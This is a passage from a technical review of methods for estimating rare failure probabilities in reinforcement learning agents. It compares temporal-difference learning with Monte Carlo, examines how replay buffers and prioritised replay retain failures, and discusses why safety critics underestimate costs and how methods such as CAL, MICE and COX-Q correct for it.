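Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, prove a related result for individual states. With plenty of data, the ratio of the temporal-difference estimate's mean squared error to the Monte Carlo estimate's is a weighted average, over later states, of the share of visits to each that came through the state being estimated. If every episode begins in the same state, that share is always 1 for the starting state, so temporal-difference learning estimates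 its value no more accurately than Monte Carlo.

The gain is larger when many starting points lead to the same later states. In the paper's example, 100 versions of a web page all lead to one checkout page, so the estimated sales rate for each version can draw on checkout data from the other 99. A tester could use ordinary episodes in the same way to compare the risk of different starting conditions, though this would not improve the estimate of p itself.

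This sharing also depends on how the tester defines a state. Cheikhi and Russo point out that the benefit disappears if the state description keeps too much of the past, and that the estimate is wrong if the description leaves out something relevant. For example, if the table for the two-gate agent records only which gate the agent is at, and the tester starts half of the second-gate fragments with one risk already taken, LSTD would put the failure probability at 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 10,000.

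### Cheng and Weare's results

Cheng and Weare tested LSTD on a chain of n states. At each step the system stays put or moves to a neighbouring state. In the long run it spends most of its time at the two ends and in the middle, and rarely visits the barriers between them. The barriers get harder to cross as n grows, although each step towards them stays reasonably likely.

They estimated two quantities for every state between the ends. One was the average time until the system reaches either end. Starting from the middle, this time grows exponentially with n. The other was the committor, here the probability of reaching the far end before the near one. This is a failure probability if the far end is a failure and the near end is a safe finish. From the state next to the safe end, their formula gives about 1 in 120 for 20 states, 1 in 4,200 for 40 and 1 in 3.6 million for 80.

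For both quantities, the relative squared error of Monte Carlo grew exponentially with n. For LSTD with a lag time of one step and evenly spread starting states, the error for a fixed number of fragments grew more slowly than n³. They checked this by repeating the estimate 30,000 times at each size, using 10n³ transitions each time, or 5.12 million for 80 states. Their formulas imply that, with 80 states and this much data, the typical error for the state next to the safe end is about 6%, and that Monte Carlo would need nearly 900 million episodes for the same accuracy.

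This result is surprising because the standard theory of linear equations suggests that LSTD should fail here. In the worst case, small errors in the estimated transition shares grow in the solution by a factor related to how long the system takes to reach an end, which is exponentially large. Cheng and Weare show that the errors LSTD actually makes are far from this worst case. For failure probabilities and a large number M of fragments, they prove that

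relative variance ≤ (1/M) × Σ S(k, l) / [μ(k) × Q(k, l)²].

The sum runs over pairs of different states (k, l), where k is not an end state. S(k, l) is the probability that a fragment starting at k finishes at l, and μ(k) is the share of fragments that start at k. Q(k, l) is the probability of getting from k to l by any route, in jumps of one lag time, before returning to k or ending somewhere else.

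A direct jump from k to l may be so rare that the data give a poor estimate of its probability. This matters little if the system can also reach l from k through a series of more likely steps, because Q is then much larger than S. In the car example, the bound is 909/M, close to the true value of 891/M.

The n³ result needs three assumptions:

- Every state that is not an end supplies at least a share α/n of the starting points, for some fixed α.
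- Transitions with probability of at least c, a constant that doesn't shrink as n grows, are enough by themselves to connect each of these states to every other state, including the ends.
- Long jumps are very unlikely. If getting from i to j takes d of the likely transitions, the probability of jumping there directly is at most C × e^(−βd²), for fixed C and β.

The relative variance is then at most (1/M) × (C/α) × e^((log c)²/β) × n³. The exponential factor doesn't depend on n, but with β = 1, it grows from about 200 to 1.6 billion when c falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The guarantee is therefore most useful for agents that approach failure gradually, through steps that are each fairly likely.

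Learning from short stretches of experience doesn't help with sudden failures. If a car's only failure is a tyre that bursts without warning once in a million trips, there are no intermediate states to start from, and LSTD needs as many trips as counting failures does.

The error also depends on the lag time. In a slower chain of 40 states, which moved a fifth as often, the error was smallest with a lag time of about 30 steps. Shorter fragments mostly ended where they began, and much longer ones lost the advantage over Monte Carlo. But this comparison holds the number of fragments fixed, and a 30-step fragment can take 30 times as long to run as a one-step fragment.

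Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction*, instead compare lag times for the same total number of steps. In their setting, every state supplies the same number of new fragments in each round of updates. If both methods start from the same estimates, several rounds of short updates have no more variance than one round of long updates. They also prove that the long-run variance of temporal-difference learning is at most that of Monte Carlo, though the two can be equal in the worst case. Both results assume good coverage from the outset, since no state is ever short of data.

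Cheng and Weare also tested LSTD without good coverage. Instead of spreading the starting states evenly, they drew them from the chain's natural long-run distribution, excluding the ends. LSTD's error then grew exponentially with n. With 80 states, the equations usually had no unique solution, so LSTD gave no estimate. The cause is too little data at the barriers. Even with 5.12 million fragments, we would expect only one or two to start at each of the rarest states, compared with about 65,000 when the starts are even. If no fragment starts at one of these states, the data don't show where the chain goes from there.

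A tester who has only logs of ordinary operation is in much the same position. Cheng and Weare didn't test fragments taken from one long run, as they would be in a log, but they expect somewhat different results because the starting points would be correlated.

### Fragments from another policy

The discussion so far assumes that the target policy chose every action. If the fragments come from another policy, temporal-difference learning has to correct for only one action at a time, which avoids the long products of probability ratios used to weight whole episodes.

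Peng (2026), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data*, analyses this approach for a table of values that the learner updates along one long run of the behaviour policy. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of transitions needed is

ρH³/(m × ε²) + h.

Here ρ is the largest ratio between the two policies' action probabilities, and ε is the allowed absolute error. H is 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of future steps that matter. The behaviour policy spends a share m of its time in its least-visited state, and h measures how long it takes to get from one state to another. The ratio ρ appears only once, whereas the bound for whole-episode weights contains ρ^H. Coverage appears through m, and halving m doubles the first term.

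Peng also proves that no method can do much better in the worst case. But the result is about discounted rewards and absolute error, so it is of little use for rare failures. To estimate a probability of one in a million to within 10%, ε must be one in 10 million, which makes 1/ε² alone 100 trillion. The car example needs only about 90,000 evenly spread transitions for a typical error of 10%.

For the two-gate agent with 20 lamp posts, whole-episode weights needed about 280 million episodes for a 10% error. A table fitted with the learning rule that Peng studies, which corrects one action at a time, needs about 1,200. In this rule, the ratio multiplies the whole difference between the old estimate and the new one. Both sides of a lamp post lead to the same next state, so the ratios there don't affect the final solution.

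The tester can also avoid ratios altogether by estimating q(s, a), the probability of failure after taking action a in state s:

q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × Σ π(a′ | s′) × q(s′, a′).

The first sum runs over next states and the second over next actions, and π is the target policy. The equation doesn't include the behaviour policy's probabilities, because the outcome of an action doesn't depend on how likely that policy was to choose it. The equation therefore suits a standard replay buffer, which doesn't store those probabilities. Learned safety critics often use some version of this equation.

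In the two-gate example, the older version of the agent takes both risks about once in 400 episodes. One such episode shows that the second risk leads to failure. The tester can then calculate the target policy's failure probability from its probabilities of taking each risk, as 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The answer is exact because all the randomness in this example comes from the policy, whose probabilities are known. In a real environment, the tester would also have to estimate how often each action leads to each next state. Like weighting, this method needs coverage.

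### Slow updates

LSTD solves all its equations at once, but most reinforcement learning systems improve their estimates through repeated small updates, which can be very slow for rare events. Suppose all the estimates start at zero except at the failure, and each sweep replaces every state's estimate with the average estimate one step later. After k sweeps, the estimate is the probability of failing within k steps, so stopping too early understates the risk.

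Strahan, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Inexact iterative numerical linear algebra for neural network-based spectral estimation*, explain that the number of sweeps needed is proportional to the average time until the process ends divided by the lag time. If the average is 10,000 steps and the lag time is one step, cutting the error by a factor of a thousand takes roughly 69,000 sweeps.

One test used a simulated particle that can get stuck in a valley between its two end states. When the valley was deep, the risk estimates were still wrong after 400 sweeps. The proposed remedy is to learn a second function alongside the risk estimate, which captures the slowest part of the particle's motion, and combine the two. Four rounds with both functions and ten ordinary rounds gave a much more accurate result.

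### Neural networks and divergence

The guarantees above hold for a finite number of states, each with its own entry in a table. Cheng and Weare leave continuous states to future work. A robot's joint angles and speeds can take far too many values for a table, so practical systems usually train a neural network to predict the risk.

Small probabilities are hard to learn with the usual squared-error objective. If the true risk is one in a million, a network that predicts zero has a squared error of only one in a trillion. Strahan and colleagues used an objective closer to the one in logistic regression, which reduced the error on a scale that emphasises probabilities near 0 and 1, without making ordinary error worse.

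The choice of objective also determines which data the tester can use. *Approximating committor functions* (Pigeon, Stoltz and Lelièvre, 2026) reviews the options for simulated molecules. Some objectives have the right solution only if the training states follow the system's natural distribution, which contains few of the states that matter most. Others work with any distribution that has good coverage, but several of these need at least two independent continuations from each starting state. A simulator can generate these, but a log normally contains only one per state.

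One proposed method alternates between training a network to estimate risk and using that estimate to sample new simulated runs. The sampling step uses adaptive multilevel splitting, which repeatedly drops the runs that have made the least progress towards the rare event and replaces them with branches of the more advanced ones. The network then trains on the new runs. The tests presented with the method were meant to illustrate it and used only two-dimensional examples.

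Temporal-difference learning needs only one continuation because it treats the estimate for the next state as fixed while it adjusts the estimate for the current one. When a neural network or another shared formula produces both estimates, changing one can also change the other, and the errors may grow without limit. Cheikhi and Russo, as well as Cheng and Weare, cite Leemon Baird's 1995 paper *Residual Algorithms* for early examples of such divergence, the best known of which is now called Baird's counterexample.

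A simpler case shows how it happens. Suppose an agent always goes from state A to state B and then to a safe end, so its true risk is zero in both states. The learner predicts a risk of w at A and 2w at B, where w is a single adjustable number. After seeing a move from A to B, it raises the prediction at A towards the one at B:

new w = w + η × (2w − w) = (1 + η) × w,

where η is the size of the update. The prediction at B rises as well, so the target moves further away.

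In the agent's own episodes, each move from A to B is followed by a move from B to the safe end. The second move lowers w by 4ηw, so w shrinks to zero, as it should. But if the training data contain more than four times as many moves from A as from B, w tends to grow. With moves from A alone and η = 0.1, w grows from 0.001 to almost 14 in 100 updates, which is impossible for a probability. Limiting predictions to between 0 and 1 would stop the growth, but the learner would eventually predict certain failure for an agent that never fails.

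The trouble comes from combining learning from estimates of the next state's value, a formula shared between states, and data that visits states in different proportions than the target policy would. A table avoids it because each state has a separate entry. Cheikhi and Russo cite two 2009 papers whose methods can reach the intended solution from off-policy data. But they also note that when the formula can't represent the true values exactly, this solution can be less accurate than one fitted directly to the outcomes of complete episodes.

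## Experiments on replay, learning speed and the states an agent sees

Many practical systems learn from off-policy data despite the risk of divergence, mainly because they can train on the same experience many times. Experiments on this reuse usually measure how fast an agent learns, and seldom how often the trained agent fails. They still help testers because they show which experience a learner keeps and which it throws away.

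### What PPO and SAC keep

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the standard on-policy algorithm for training legged robots in simulation. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a widely used off-policy algorithm. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, trained robots with both and collected the same amount of data for each.

In each round of training, 8,192 simulated robots take 24 steps each, producing about 197,000 transitions. PPO goes through this batch five times, in four parts each time, making 20 updates. It then discards the batch and collects a new one with the updated policy. Each batch becomes slightly off-policy after its first update. *Policy as Data* (2026) explains that PPO handles this by reusing data only briefly and limiting how far the policy can drift while reusing it.

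SAC adds the same 197,000 transitions to a replay buffer that holds 5 million. It then makes 200 updates, each using 8,192 transitions drawn at random from the whole buffer. It uses each transition about eight times before newer data replace it about 25 rounds later.

SAC's critic is a network that predicts future reward from a state and an action. It learns from an equation like the one for q(s, a) above, with reward in place of failure and a bonus for acting randomly, so SAC doesn't need the old policy's action probabilities.

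The buffer needs to record why each episode ended. Simulators stop episodes after a fixed number of steps, and training a critic as if these timeouts were real endings wrongly sets the reward that could have followed to zero. Sabatini and colleagues therefore store a separate timeout flag. A tester who counts failures in a buffer also needs this flag, because a fall and a timeout can otherwise look the same.

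### How fast the two kinds of learner improve

*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 on 18 simulated control tasks. TD-MPC2 is an off-policy method that also learns a model of its environment. SAC and TD-MPC2 were generally more sample-efficient, meaning that they needed fewer steps of experience to perform well. PPO often took less time, because it ran 2,048 copies of the environment in parallel while the other two ran one each. These are common settings for each method, but the result doesn't show which would be faster if all three ran the same number of copies.

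SAC also takes longer per training step. In *RobustRLlib* (2026), PPO took 0.8 hours to train on 2 million steps of a simulated walking task, while SAC took 1.6 hours for 1 million.

SAC's advantage of needing fewer steps can disappear when it also uses thousands of parallel environments. Sabatini and colleagues had to modify SAC to make it train well in this setting. With the same amount of data, the modified SAC matched PPO on five four-legged robots and beat it on two humanoids, but it took longer. *CRAX* (2026) compared PPO and SAC, along with versions of both designed to limit a safety cost, giving each algorithm 500 million steps on four tasks. Neither the on-policy nor the off-policy algorithms did consistently better, and off-policy training was about three times slower.

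A faster version of SAC has again reversed the result on training time. In *FlashSAC*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained their method for 50 million steps on 25 tasks. They trained PPO for 200 million steps, which took about three times as much computing. The two performed similarly on simpler tasks, but FlashSAC was clearly better at controlling humanoids and robot hands. A real humanoid could climb stairs after about 4 hours of training in simulation with FlashSAC, compared with nearly 20 hours with PPO.

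FlashSAC makes only two updates of 2,048 samples each for every 1,024 new transitions, so it uses each transition about four times. PPO uses each one five times in the legged-robot experiments, so heavier reuse can't explain FlashSAC's advantage. Kim and colleagues credit the wider range of experience in the buffer, but they also used a much larger network than usual and several methods to stabilise it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replay.

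On-policy methods have improved as well. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues, 2025) describes REPPO, which improves its policy through a critic, as SAC does, but trains the critic only on the newest batch. REPPO reached about 33% higher normalised reward than PPO in a similar time, and performed about as well as FastTD3, an off-policy method whose default buffer holds more than 10 million transitions.

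Replay still has a clear advantage when experience is scarce. Kim and colleagues also tested 40 tasks with a single copy of the environment, where PPO did particularly badly. When simulation takes little compute and runs in parallel, the result depends more on the algorithm's design than on whether it keeps a replay buffer.

### Buffer size, replay ratio and age

Panahi, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint Replay*, point out that nearly all off-policy learners with neural networks still follow DQN, an early program that learned to play Atari games. These learners sample uniformly at random from a buffer that usually holds one million transitions. In the standard setting, DQN draws 32 transitions after every four steps of play, so it uses each one eight times on average. If the buffer contains a single failure, about one update in 31,000 includes it.

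Fedus and colleagues separate three properties of a buffer. Its capacity is the number of transitions it holds. The replay ratio is the number of updates per new transition, which is 0.25 for DQN. The age of a transition is the number of updates since the agent produced it. In a full buffer,

age of the oldest transition = capacity × replay ratio.

Making a buffer ten times larger at the same replay ratio therefore also makes its oldest data ten times older. To separate these effects, Fedus and colleagues varied capacity and age independently on 14 Atari games. They used Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, and kept the total number of updates fixed. The table gives the median change in performance relative to the usual settings:

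| Capacity | Oldest data: 25,000 updates | Oldest data: 250,000 updates | Oldest data: 2.5 million updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | −31.9% | −70.0% | −78.1% |
| 1 million | +16.9% | 0 (usual settings) | −56.8% |
| 10 million | Not tested | +18.3% | +28.7% |

Larger buffers improved performance, and older data usually reduced it. The exception in the bottom row came from *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where rewards are very hard to find. Agents that trained only on recent data did much worse at these games and seemed unable to find the reward. The rare events here are successes, but a buffer that favours recent data could also lose the few informative failures, even while improving average performance.

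The benefit of a large buffer also depends on the learning rule. Plain DQN gained almost nothing from a tenfold increase in capacity, while Rainbow benefited, mainly because it adds up the actual rewards over several steps before relying on an estimate. Kim and colleagues found that performance improved as the buffer grew to 10 million transitions, but a buffer of 50 million slowed learning because the program drew recent, better experience less often.

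More updates per step help only up to a point. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) tested four Atari games and found that a replay ratio of 8 reduced performance in some but helped in *Bank Heist*, where rewards are sparser.

Panahi and colleagues show that much smaller replay buffers can work if the stored transitions stay connected. Their method keeps the newest transitions in full and compresses older ones into longer transitions, each spanning several steps and ending where the next begins. It matched a full buffer in a pinball game and 12 Atari games with 10 to 50 times less storage.

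In a separate test, the researchers kept only every tenth transition and dropped those in between. The learner then relied on estimates for states it never updated, and its predictions diverged. A tester who saved only the final step of each failure could face a similar problem, because a learner also needs the steps that lead from ordinary states to the failure.

### Prioritised replay

With uniform sampling, a program replays a rare failure no more often than any routine transition. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, proposed replaying surprising transitions more often. They measure surprise by the temporal-difference error δ, the gap between the current estimate and a new one based on the reward and the next state. The program draws transition i with probability

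P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σ pₖ^α,

where the sum runs over all stored transitions. In one version, the priority pᵢ is |δᵢ| plus a small constant, which gives every transition some chance of selection. In the other, pᵢ is 1 divided by the transition's rank when the program sorts the buffer by |δ|. The exponent α controls the strength of the effect, and α = 0 gives uniform sampling.

The researchers illustrated the idea with an artificial task called Blind Cliffwalk. The agent must choose the right one of two actions in each of n successive states. A wrong choice ends the episode, and only the last right choice earns a reward. An agent that acts at random succeeds with probability 2^(−n), or about 1 in 65,000 for 16 states.

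Each learner had a memory in which only one transition had earned the reward, and the experiment measured how many updates it took to learn the correct values. An idealised learner, which always replayed the transition that would reduce its overall error the most, needed exponentially fewer updates than one that sampled uniformly. Both practical versions of prioritised replay also gave large speed-ups. The order of updates matters because information about the reward spreads backwards from state to state, so updates in the wrong order achieve little. Prioritising can only speed up learning about a rare failure if the agent has already recorded one in memory.

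Replaying some transitions more often also changes the values that the learner settles on. Schaul and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each update by

wᵢ = [1/(N × P(i))]^β,

where N is the number of stored transitions. They then scale the weights so that the largest is 1. Setting β = 1 corrects fully for the uneven sampling. With the first version of the priorities, they used α = 0.6 and raised β from 0.4 to 1 over the course of training.

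Suppose one transition has an error of 1 and all the others have an error of 0.01. Ignoring the small constant, the program draws the surprising transition about 16 times as often as any other. With β = 0.4, its error counts about five times as much as it would under uniform sampling. With β = 1, it counts the same. At most, these weights restore uniform sampling from the buffer, which still contains transitions from a mixture of older policies. They don't convert one policy's failure rate into another's, which requires a different set of importance weights.

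Adding prioritised replay to DQN improved its results on 41 of 49 Atari games, but later findings are mixed. Zha, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *Experience Replay Optimization*, tested prioritised replay on eight continuous control tasks with DDPG, an off-policy algorithm. The proportional version helped very slightly on five tasks, and the rank-based version made performance worse on four. They suggest that transitions with large errors may be far from what the current policy does. Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, tried several variants on control tasks, and none of the variants consistently beat uniform sampling.

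The amount of reuse may explain some of the disagreement. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested a new non-uniform scheme that beat uniform, error-based and recency-based sampling when the learner used each transition only a few times, as often happens with thousands of parallel environments. The scheme made little difference when reuse was high. A simple calculation suggests that this is because uniform sampling misses many transitions when reuse is low. With an average of one draw per transition, it misses about 37% of them entirely, compared with 0.03% with an average of eight.

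Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* that prioritised replay also favours random outcomes that no amount of learning could predict. Rare failures can be outcomes of this kind. Suppose a critic correctly predicts a one-in-a-million risk that a tyre will burst. When a tyre bursts, the error is almost 1, and it should stay almost 1 at every replay because the prediction was already right. The program would keep replaying the burst even though it had nothing left to learn from it.

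Carrasco-Davis and colleagues instead train several critics and use their disagreement, among other things, to estimate how much of the uncertainty further learning could remove. Prioritising by this estimate beat prioritising by error on 57 Atari games.

### What a buffer contains once the agent is good

The humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested fell about once in 110,000 episodes. If each episode lasts 200 steps, a replay buffer of one million transitions holds 5,000 episodes. If the finished agent had produced all of them, the buffer would contain about 0.05 falls on average (5,000/110,000), with a 96% chance of containing none. A buffer of 10 million transitions would still contain only 0.45 falls on average.

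A real buffer may well contain more failures, but nearly all of them would come from older versions of the agent or from exploration noise, the randomness added to actions during training. If 500 of the 5,000 episodes came from a version that failed once in 100 episodes, that version would contribute about five failures, over 100 times as many as we would expect from the finished agent in the other 4,500.

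Exploration noise has a similar effect. An agent that takes a random action 1% of the time takes about two in each 200-step episode. Only 13% of its episodes, or about 670 of the 5,000, contain no random action. If the deployed agent acts without this noise, a fall caused by a random action is weak evidence about how often that agent will fall. FlashSAC deliberately strengthens the effect by repeating the same random disturbance for several steps, which takes the agent further from its usual behaviour.

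Kim and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand for one million steps to turn a cube and kept every transition in a replay buffer. They then ran the final policy for another million steps. When they plotted the cube's position against the finger movements, the buffer covered a much wider range than the final policy's data.

The contrast was probably greater than usual because the buffer held data going back to the start of training. The plots also don't show how many of the extra states lie on a path to a failure the final policy could still have.

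An on-policy learner sees fewer failures as it improves. In the legged-robot experiments, each PPO batch has about as many transitions as 980 episodes of 200 steps. An agent as reliable as the humanoid would fail in only about one batch in 110, and PPO would use that failure five times and then discard it. Kim and colleagues argue that losing rare experiences can make a network forget what it learned from them, which is one reason they use a large buffer.

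An off-policy learner keeps its failures for longer than an on-policy one, though not indefinitely, and they may come from mistakes it no longer makes. In the legged-robot experiments, SAC's buffer covers only about the last 25 of 800 training rounds, so by the end it no longer holds the early falls. Anyone who wants to use those falls later, for example to choose difficult starting conditions for tests, has to save them separately.

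### Learning speed and failure rates

None of these comparisons estimated the probability of a rare failure. Most measured average reward, which hardly changes with the failure rate when failures are rare. For example, if an agent loses its entire reward for an episode when it fails, an agent that fails once in 1,000 episodes earns only about 0.1% less than one that fails once in 100,000, even though it fails 100 times as often.

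The number of test episodes is also far too small to measure rare failures. Hamed and colleagues tested how well each policy coped with changed physical conditions by running 10 episodes in each of 30 versions of the environment (two sets of 15). An agent as reliable as the humanoid would have only about a 0.27% chance of falling even once in those 300 episodes. They tested only the best of several training runs, so the results don't show how much failure rates vary between runs.

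Voelcker and colleagues counted a training run as reliable if its performance reached a high threshold and never dropped below it again. By the end of training, about four in five REPPO runs met this standard, roughly 40 percentage points more than with PPO. But the standard is based on overall performance during training, so a policy that fails once in every 1,000 episodes could easily meet it.

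*CRAX* is more relevant to rare failures because it records safety costs as well as reward, but an average cost can also hide a rare, serious failure. Efficient learning does not guarantee good predictions of risk either. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) reports that off-policy methods use data efficiently but tend to underestimate future costs, which often leads to unsafe policies.

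## Experiments on risk estimates learned from replayed data

The cost predictions that Li and colleagues describe as too low come from safety critics, networks that predict future failure or cost from a state and an action. Off-policy learners train these critics on the replay buffer and use them to keep the policy within a safety limit. A tester could also average an accurate critic's predictions over ordinary starting states to get the failure probability without running more episodes.

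### How a safety critic constrains a policy

Safe reinforcement learning usually gives each step a cost as well as a reward. The cost might be 1 whenever a robot exceeds a speed limit, or 10 when a car crashes. The learner then has to

maximise E[R(s, a)] subject to E[C(s, a)] ≤ d,

where R is the expected future reward, C the expected future cost and d the limit. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual way to solve this, which folds the limit into a single expression:

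min over λ ≥ 0, max over policies, of E[R(s, a) − λ × (C(s, a) − d)].

The number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, sets how heavily the policy is penalized for cost. The program alternates between improving the policy with λ fixed and adjusting λ. It raises λ when the predicted cost is above d and lowers it, at most to zero, when the predicted cost is below d.

For each stored transition, the program moves the critic's estimate C(s, a) towards c + γ × C(s′, a′), where c is the recorded cost, s′ the next state and a′ an action the current policy would choose there. This is the earlier equation for q(s, a) with a discount factor and costs that can recur many times in an episode. C is a failure probability only if the cost is 1 at a failure and 0 otherwise, the failure ends the episode, and γ is 1. Li and colleagues' driving tests used a cost of 10 and γ = 0.975, so their critics' output was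 not a probability.

Wu and colleagues point out that errors in predicted cost matter more than errors in predicted reward. A reward critic can be far off and still help if it ranks the actions correctly, but the program has to compare the predicted cost with a fixed limit. If the limit is 25, the true cost is 26 and the predicted cost is 24, the penalty weight λ falls when it should rise.

### Why the predictions are too low

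Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and the critic is equally likely to predict 8 or 12 for each, independently. Each prediction is right on average. But the lower of the two predictions is 8 three times out of four, so if the policy picks the action with the lower prediction, the average prediction for the chosen action is 9. With ten such actions, it is almost exactly 8. Whenever λ is above zero, the policy is trained to reduce predicted cost, so it favours the actions whose costs the critic underestimates most.

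Temporal-difference learning then passes the error to earlier states, because the low prediction becomes part of the training target for the previous state. If each step lowers the estimate by 1 and γ is 0.99, the total error can grow to nearly 100.

Replay can make underestimates of cost harder to correct. When the policy switches to an action because its predicted cost is too low, the buffer may contain few examples of that action. New episodes will eventually add some, but if the action causes a crash only once in 1,000 attempts, collecting the evidence may take thousands of attempts.

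Wu and colleagues measured the error in the critic's cost predictions in SAC-Lag, a version of SAC with a Lagrange multiplier. At intervals during training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes, averaged the discounted cost and compared it with the critic's prediction. In both tasks they show, the predictions were far too low and the policy did poorly at staying within its cost limit.

On-policy training has the same problem. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding et al., 2025) tested two on-policy methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian, and measured the true cost over 1,000 episodes each time. Both methods consistently underestimated it across several environments. Fresh data therefore don't remove the bias, because the policy still favours actions with low predicted costs. This experiment and the SAC-Lag one used different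 algorithms, so comparing them doesn't show how much of SAC-Lag's error came from replay.

### Corrections that raise the estimate

Wu and colleagues' remedy is to train several cost critics, which differ only in their initial weights, and to replace the prediction with an upper confidence bound:

C_upper = average prediction + k × standard deviation of the predictions.

The experiments used four or six critics, usually with k set to 0.5. The policy avoids actions with uncertain costs as well as those with high predicted costs. A further penalty stabilizes the policy near the cost limit, and the complete method is called CAL.

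The corrected predictions were generally higher than the measured cost and moved closer to it during training. However, in a button-pressing task with sparse costs, they did not overestimate the cost early in training. With k = 0, the policy never settled within the limit in two tasks. CAL achieved rewards comparable to those of the best on-policy methods with far fewer training steps than the 5 million they used. None of the on-policy methods stayed within the limit on every task.

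Gao and colleagues' method, MICE, instead stores the unsafe states that the previous version of the policy visited and adds an extra cost near them. It compares each new state with the ten most similar stored ones and adds a larger cost the closer they are. To avoid overcorrecting, it adjusts this extra cost according to the gap between the critic's predictions and the costs in the current policy's own episodes.

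In tests with 10 million training steps, this brought the bias close to zero and greatly reduced violations of the limit. Adding a constant to the cost worked less well. A constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, so making the critic more pessimistic does not guarantee a safer policy.

Li and colleagues' method, COX-Q, trains critics that predict a range of possible costs, and in some tasks it discards the lowest predictions. It also limits how far the agent explores in directions that the critics consider costly. In navigation tasks, the bias in its cost estimates shrank to about zero by the end of training. Early in training, when the agent had seen few costs, the critics underestimated them and the agent exceeded its cost limit. Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are sparse, the main obstacle is underestimating them, rather than how the agent explores.

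An upper confidence bound can be useful for guiding a policy even when it is a poor estimate of p. Suppose an agent fails once in 100,000 episodes, and four critics predict failure probabilities of 0, 0, 0 and 0.004 for its starting state. With k = 0.5, the bound is about 1 in 540, nearly 190 times too high. If all four predict zero, the standard deviation and the bound are also zero. This can easily happen when the critics learn from the same buffer, which contains no failures. Li and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in COX-Q, whose critics' predictions may be too similar in unfamiliar situations.

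### Off-policy and on-policy results

Li and colleagues' driving experiment comes closest to comparing failure rates. They trained each method for 512,000 steps in three simulated traffic scenarios, with a cost limit of almost zero, and then ran 2,000 test episodes per scenario. The on-policy method was CPPOPID, a version of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. ORAC, an off-policy method, explores optimistically with no limit on the cost incurred during exploration.

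| Method | Unsafe test episodes: overtaking | Unsafe test episodes: intersection | Unsafe test episodes: T-junction | Collisions and off-road events in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID (on-policy) | 430 | 214 | 289 | 14,179 |
| SAC-Lag | 196 | 53 | 81 | 5,290 |
| CAL | 193 | 24 | 36 | 3,958 |
| ORAC | 100 | 19 | 33 | 10,641 |
| COX-Q | 103 | 14 | 21 | 4,582 |

The test columns add up collisions, driving off the road and serious rule violations. The last column combines all three scenarios and leaves out the first 5,120 steps of each run.

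Every off-policy method was safer than CPPOPID in both training and testing. COX-Q did best in two of the three tests, although CAL had fewer accidents in training. ORAC's good result in overtaking is misleading, because its car ran out of time in 887 of the 2,000 episodes.

Li and colleagues trained each method only once per scenario, so the smaller differences may be due to luck. Even if we ignore variation between training runs, a count of 14 unsafe episodes has a typical relative error of 27%. With more training, the on-policy method might also have caught up.

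A newer comparison has the same limitation. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, observe that λ falls once a policy is safe, so training for reward can push the policy back over the limit. Their method searches for small changes to the policy's actions that would lower the predicted cost, and trains the policy towards them. They tested two off-policy versions on eight tasks with a cost limit of 25, running 500 episodes per method after training. Average costs were at most 15.6 in every task. Of the on-policy methods trained for the same number of steps, CPO exceeded the limit in six tasks and CUP in two. Liu and colleagues note that on-policy methods may need more steps. Training lasted only 1 million or 3 million steps, compared with 10 million in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

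Individual episodes can also exceed the cost limit when the average is below it. In one button-pressing task, the SAC version of the method had an average cost of 14.4 with a standard deviation of 19.6. A standard deviation that large is possible only if some episodes had costs above the limit of 25.

### Separate buffers and the base rate

Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, store safe and unsafe transitions in separate buffers so that their critic keeps training on failures even when the improving policy rarely produces new ones. The critic predicts whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay up for a set number of steps, and a horizon of half a second worked best. In their listed settings, each training batch draws 20% of its transitions from the safe buffer and 80% from the unsafe one.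 They train the policy with PPO, but the critic also learns from data collected by older policies.

The critic's output looks like a probability, and Ju and colleagues interpret it as one. But the network learns from batches in which four out of five examples end in failure. If it learned nothing about individual states, it would predict an 80% risk everywhere. To recover the real risk, a tester has to correct the odds, which are the probability of failure divided by the probability of safety:

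real odds = predicted odds × (real odds of an unsafe example) / (odds of an unsafe example in the batch).

Suppose that one in 100,000 of the states the finished robot visits leads to a fall within the critic's time horizon. The odds of an unsafe example are then 1 to 99,999 in operation and 4 to 1 in the batch, so the correction divides the predicted odds by about 400,000:

| Predicted risk | Corrected risk |
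|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 400,000 |
| 80% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 4,000 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 41 |

The tester could instead correct the training by weighting each unsafe example by 0.0000125 and each safe one by 5. These weights restore the proportions of unsafe and safe examples found in real operation, unlike the weights in prioritised replay.

Both corrections need the real share of unsafe states, which is close to what the tester wanted to find out. Estimating it from the buffers would give the share for a mixture of older policies. They also assume that the stored failures resemble those of the finished robot, but the unsafe buffer is designed to keep old failures.

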